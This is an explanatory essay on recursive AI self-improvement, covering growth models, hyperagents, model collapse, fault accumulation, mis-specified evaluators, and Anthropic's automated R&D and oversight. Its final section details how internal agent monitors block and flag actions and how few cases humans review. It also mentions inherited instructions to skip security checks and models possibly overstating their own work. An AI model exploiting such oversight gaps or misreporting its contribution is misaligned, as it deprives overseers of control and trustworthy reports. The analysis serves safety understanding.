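When r is below 1, the system keeps improving but its growth rate falls. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the model has to fail before then, but progress could be very fast until it does.

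Any r above 0 means that capability helps further development, so a system can contribute to its own improvement without causing an explosion. The value of r also depends on how one measures capability. A system whose test score rises by ten points a year might also be halving its training costs every year, so its growth would be linear when measured by score and exponential when measured by training efficiency.

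### What raises and lowers r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. They split r into two parts:

r = s + c × e

The first part, s, is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is high if discoveries open up further ideas and low if the easy ideas run out. The second part, c × e, is the feedback through AI. A 1% rise in efficiency makes models e% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability makes research c% more productive. If s = 0.4, c = 0.5 and e = 0.8, then r is 0.8. If better research agents raise c to 0.8, r becomes 1.04.

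In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s alone has been well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, though Good thought they unquestionably would. Even if AI did all the research, r could stay below 1 because ideas were getting harder to find.

Bottlenecks lower r by reducing c or e. Research may need human judgement that AI lacks, or experiments may need more computing power than a laboratory has. A shortage of good data could also keep more efficient training from producing more capable models.

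Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, 50 for a process that AI can improve and 50 for one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces it to 50.5. Training can never become more than twice as efficient, however much AI improves the first process. Progress may therefore come in a spurt that ends once that process takes almost no computing.

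When AI speeds up only some steps of development, the remaining steps limit the overall gain, a constraint engineers know as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

More capable models bring in revenue, which can relax some of these limits by paying for more chips and data. This loop is slower than the research loop, but it could sustain acceleration even when the research loop alone is too weak.

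### Why fast progress proves little

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to one small gain over successive development cycles. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the average number of people that each infected person infects. For AI, he defines it as

R = χa/σ

where a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a = 0.3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, R is 0.75. A gain of 1 then leads to a further gain of 0.75, which leads to one of 0.56, and so on until the effect dies out. If the laboratory gets better at using what its models produce and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the gains grow, although the models are no more capable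 than before.

The overall speed of research doesn't appear in the formula. A laboratory that doubles its staff and computing power might progress much faster while R stays at 0.75, and one that has just passed R = 1 might look no different from the year before. To tell these cases apart, researchers must measure how much a gain in one cycle adds to the next, because a steep benchmark curve doesn't show this.

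The length of a development cycle limits how fast gains can multiply. If R is 1.2 and a new model takes six months to develop, an initial gain can grow by a factor of at most about 1.2 every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between. Amplification can end when σ rises, as it would near the limits of a particular approach to AI.

Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gain at one also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. Their combined R is 1.1, so improvements grow even though they would fade in either laboratory alone. A laboratory that measured only its own loop would miss this combined growth.

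### An editable improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can test only a limited form of feedback, because the procedure for choosing what its agents improve is fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The language model, the method for selecting parent agents and the tests stay fixed.

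This matters most outside programming, because a better coding agent may also be better at rewriting its own code, but a better poetry-writing agent probably won't be. The researchers therefore ran the system for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

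| Version of the system | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The second row shows that the editable meta agent helped, since the system did much worse without it. But the zeros make the difference look larger than it is. The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly. The system's lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was small enough to be due to chance.

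The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and stopped them from changing any further. Each had 50 iterations to improve a task agent that initially scored zero:

| What the researchers transferred | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
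| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the agents carried over skill at improving agents rather than skill at the earlier tasks. The meta agents had written tools to help them make improvements, including a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory of what had gone wrong. In one note, a meta agent recorded that a reviewer had become too lenient after an overcorrection and proposed explicit reasons for rejecting papers. Here too, the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format, and fixing this may account for part of the gain.

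It is less clear whether such skills keep accumulating. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave the system a faster start, but the inexperienced version nearly caught up given enough time.

Zhang and colleagues note that further gains get harder to achieve as scores rise, so a small difference near the top could still matter. They also say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. To show that r is above 1, they would have to find that later meta agents keep producing larger proportional gains than earlier ones on tasks with room for improvement.

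### Training on the system's own output

A self-improvement loop can level off because it has reached the highest possible score, or because its judge can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, as happens in repeated self-correction. A model that trains on its own output can also get worse. Chen and colleagues count such collapse, limited computing power and the need for outside evidence among the main limits on open-ended self-improvement.

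Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When a model writes training text for its successor, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and the model writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the successor can't learn the fact from that text, and neither can any later model. Small errors in what remains also build up, because each model is trained on the previous one's mistakes.

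In this experiment, each generation's output mostly replaced the earlier data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can keep the original human data and add the new output to it. They analysed linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line to data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times the original error. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

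Keeping the original data prevents collapse but doesn't make the system better than that data. For further progress, something has to separate good output from bad, such as tests that a program must pass. The original data also protect against errors only if the loop can't alter or discard them. (Agents such as the hyperagents, whose language model never changes, avoid this form of collapse altogether.)

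### Faults that build up along a lineage

A lineage also accumulates faults that its tests have missed. If each accepted change has probability p of introducing a hidden fault, and the faults are independent and nobody removes them, the probability that a line of n changes contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each change that an approval process accepts has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, a version produced by 80 accepted changes has a 55% chance of containing at least one fault. To keep that chance below 5%, at most about one accepted change in 1,560 could introduce a fault.

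Later edits may remove some faults by accident, and periodic audits can find others. But assuming that faults are independent may also be too optimistic, because a fault in the code that writes or approves changes can make further faults more likely, and every descendant of a faulty version may inherit its fault. In the experiment with tampered tasks that Pu and colleagues describe, for example, later versions inherited an instruction to skip a security check.

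Faster improvement makes this worse even if p stays the same. A system that makes 80 changes a year has a year to find its first faults before the probability reaches 55%, but it would have only a week if it made 80 changes a week.

Thorough testing also takes time, during which development continues. If capability doubles every D months and validation takes L months, then by the time a version has passed, the newest version is

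2^(L/D)

times as capable. With D = 4 and L = 2, that is about 1.4 times. If development speeds up so that capability doubles every two months, and validation still takes two, the newest version is twice as capable as the validated one.

A laboratory could avoid the risk by using only validated versions, but in a recursive loop the newest version is also the most useful for building the next. Waiting two months before using it slows the loop, so the pressure to skip the wait increases with the value of each gain.

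### Better search for the wrong target

More capable systems search for improvements more effectively. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that if the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, better search only makes the system reach the wrong result faster.

In their model, an agent's behaviour is a single number, the probability of choosing the first of two actions. Each generation, the agent tries n variants of itself. Each variant moves a random fraction of the way from the agent's present behaviour towards the evaluator's target. The evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

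Suppose the best behaviour is 0.60, but the evaluator's target is 0.80. The agent starts at 0.40, a variant can close up to half the gap, and learning closes a tenth of what remains. On average, its behaviour changes as follows:

| Generation | One variant | Ten variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With ten variants, the agent reaches the best behaviour in one generation and then moves past it. The evaluator registers an improvement in every generation, but by the paper's measure of true performance the agent ends up worse than it started, with a loss of 0.105 at 0.80 compared with 0.081 at 0.40.

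The theorem shows that the agent approaches any wrong target as fast as it would approach a correct one. More variants raise this rate, and the true loss settles at a fixed level above zero. The speed at which the score improves therefore does not indicate whether the target is right.

Real outcomes can still correct the error if some agents behave correctly and the others do not displace them. In the model, agents that do better in the real environment leave more descendants. But this correction is slowest when the target is nearly right. If one agent in 10,000 starts with the best behaviour, its descendants need roughly 90 generations to make up half the population when the evaluator's target is 0.80, and about 11,000 generations when it is 0.62. The smaller error does little harm in each generation but lasts much longer.

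The model leaves out much of what makes real evaluation difficult, since its evaluator never changes and its agents can't tamper with it.

### Laboratories whose models help build their successors

If staff count as part of the system, the largest improvement loops today are AI laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

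The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's models made these ratings from internal work records. A model that favours its own work could overstate its contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

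Even an accurate index would measure how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would get done about 1.35 times as fast. If supervising Claude took people as long as doing that share themselves, the work would get done no faster.

From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data, unreleased results and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 times when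 it released its model Haiku 5.5, but METR's figure also included newer models.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, which is compatible with Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

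Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

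A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. To do so, the growth rate would have to keep rising even if staff and computing power stopped growing. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up, but computing power was still growing, and progress might have slowed if it hadn't been.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimated that for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain since coding agents arrived is 9% per point. Over ten points, research would become about four times as productive at 15% per point and about 2.4 times as productive at 9%.

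The 9% figure is based on the gains AI engineers reportedly get from using AI, and such reports are unreliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. The true return could therefore be lower than 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

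AI development can speed up substantially before a laboratory automates all its research. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. By the autumn, METR had found a large speed-up at a company whose researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

### Whether monitoring improves at the same rate

Models that speed up research could also speed up the work of monitoring it. In August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases.

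People thus saw one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the agents produced ten times as much work, the automated monitors could probably scale with it, but people still reading 50 cases a week would see one in 20,000. These figures also cover only what the monitors caught. To find out what the monitors miss, Anthropic would have to test them on known failures, as Wu does.

During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They don't measure how much safer the models became.

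Automated safety research may also gain less from better models than capability research does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A laboratory can measure within days whether a change makes training cheaper. It is harder to tell whether a new training method has stopped a model from deceiving people in general or only on the known tests. If automated researchers use scores on those tests to improve their methods, they face the problem Lo and Zhao describe, and more capable researchers would reach the wrong result sooner.

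Measuring capability is becoming harder too. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours after a year, or more than three working weeks. To test a model at that level, people would have to design tasks that long and spend weeks establishing how long they take.

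Validation that takes two months today could take longer as models improve. If validation took four months and capability still doubled every four months, the newest model would be twice as capable as the latest validated one. If validation took eight months, the newest model would be four times as capable.
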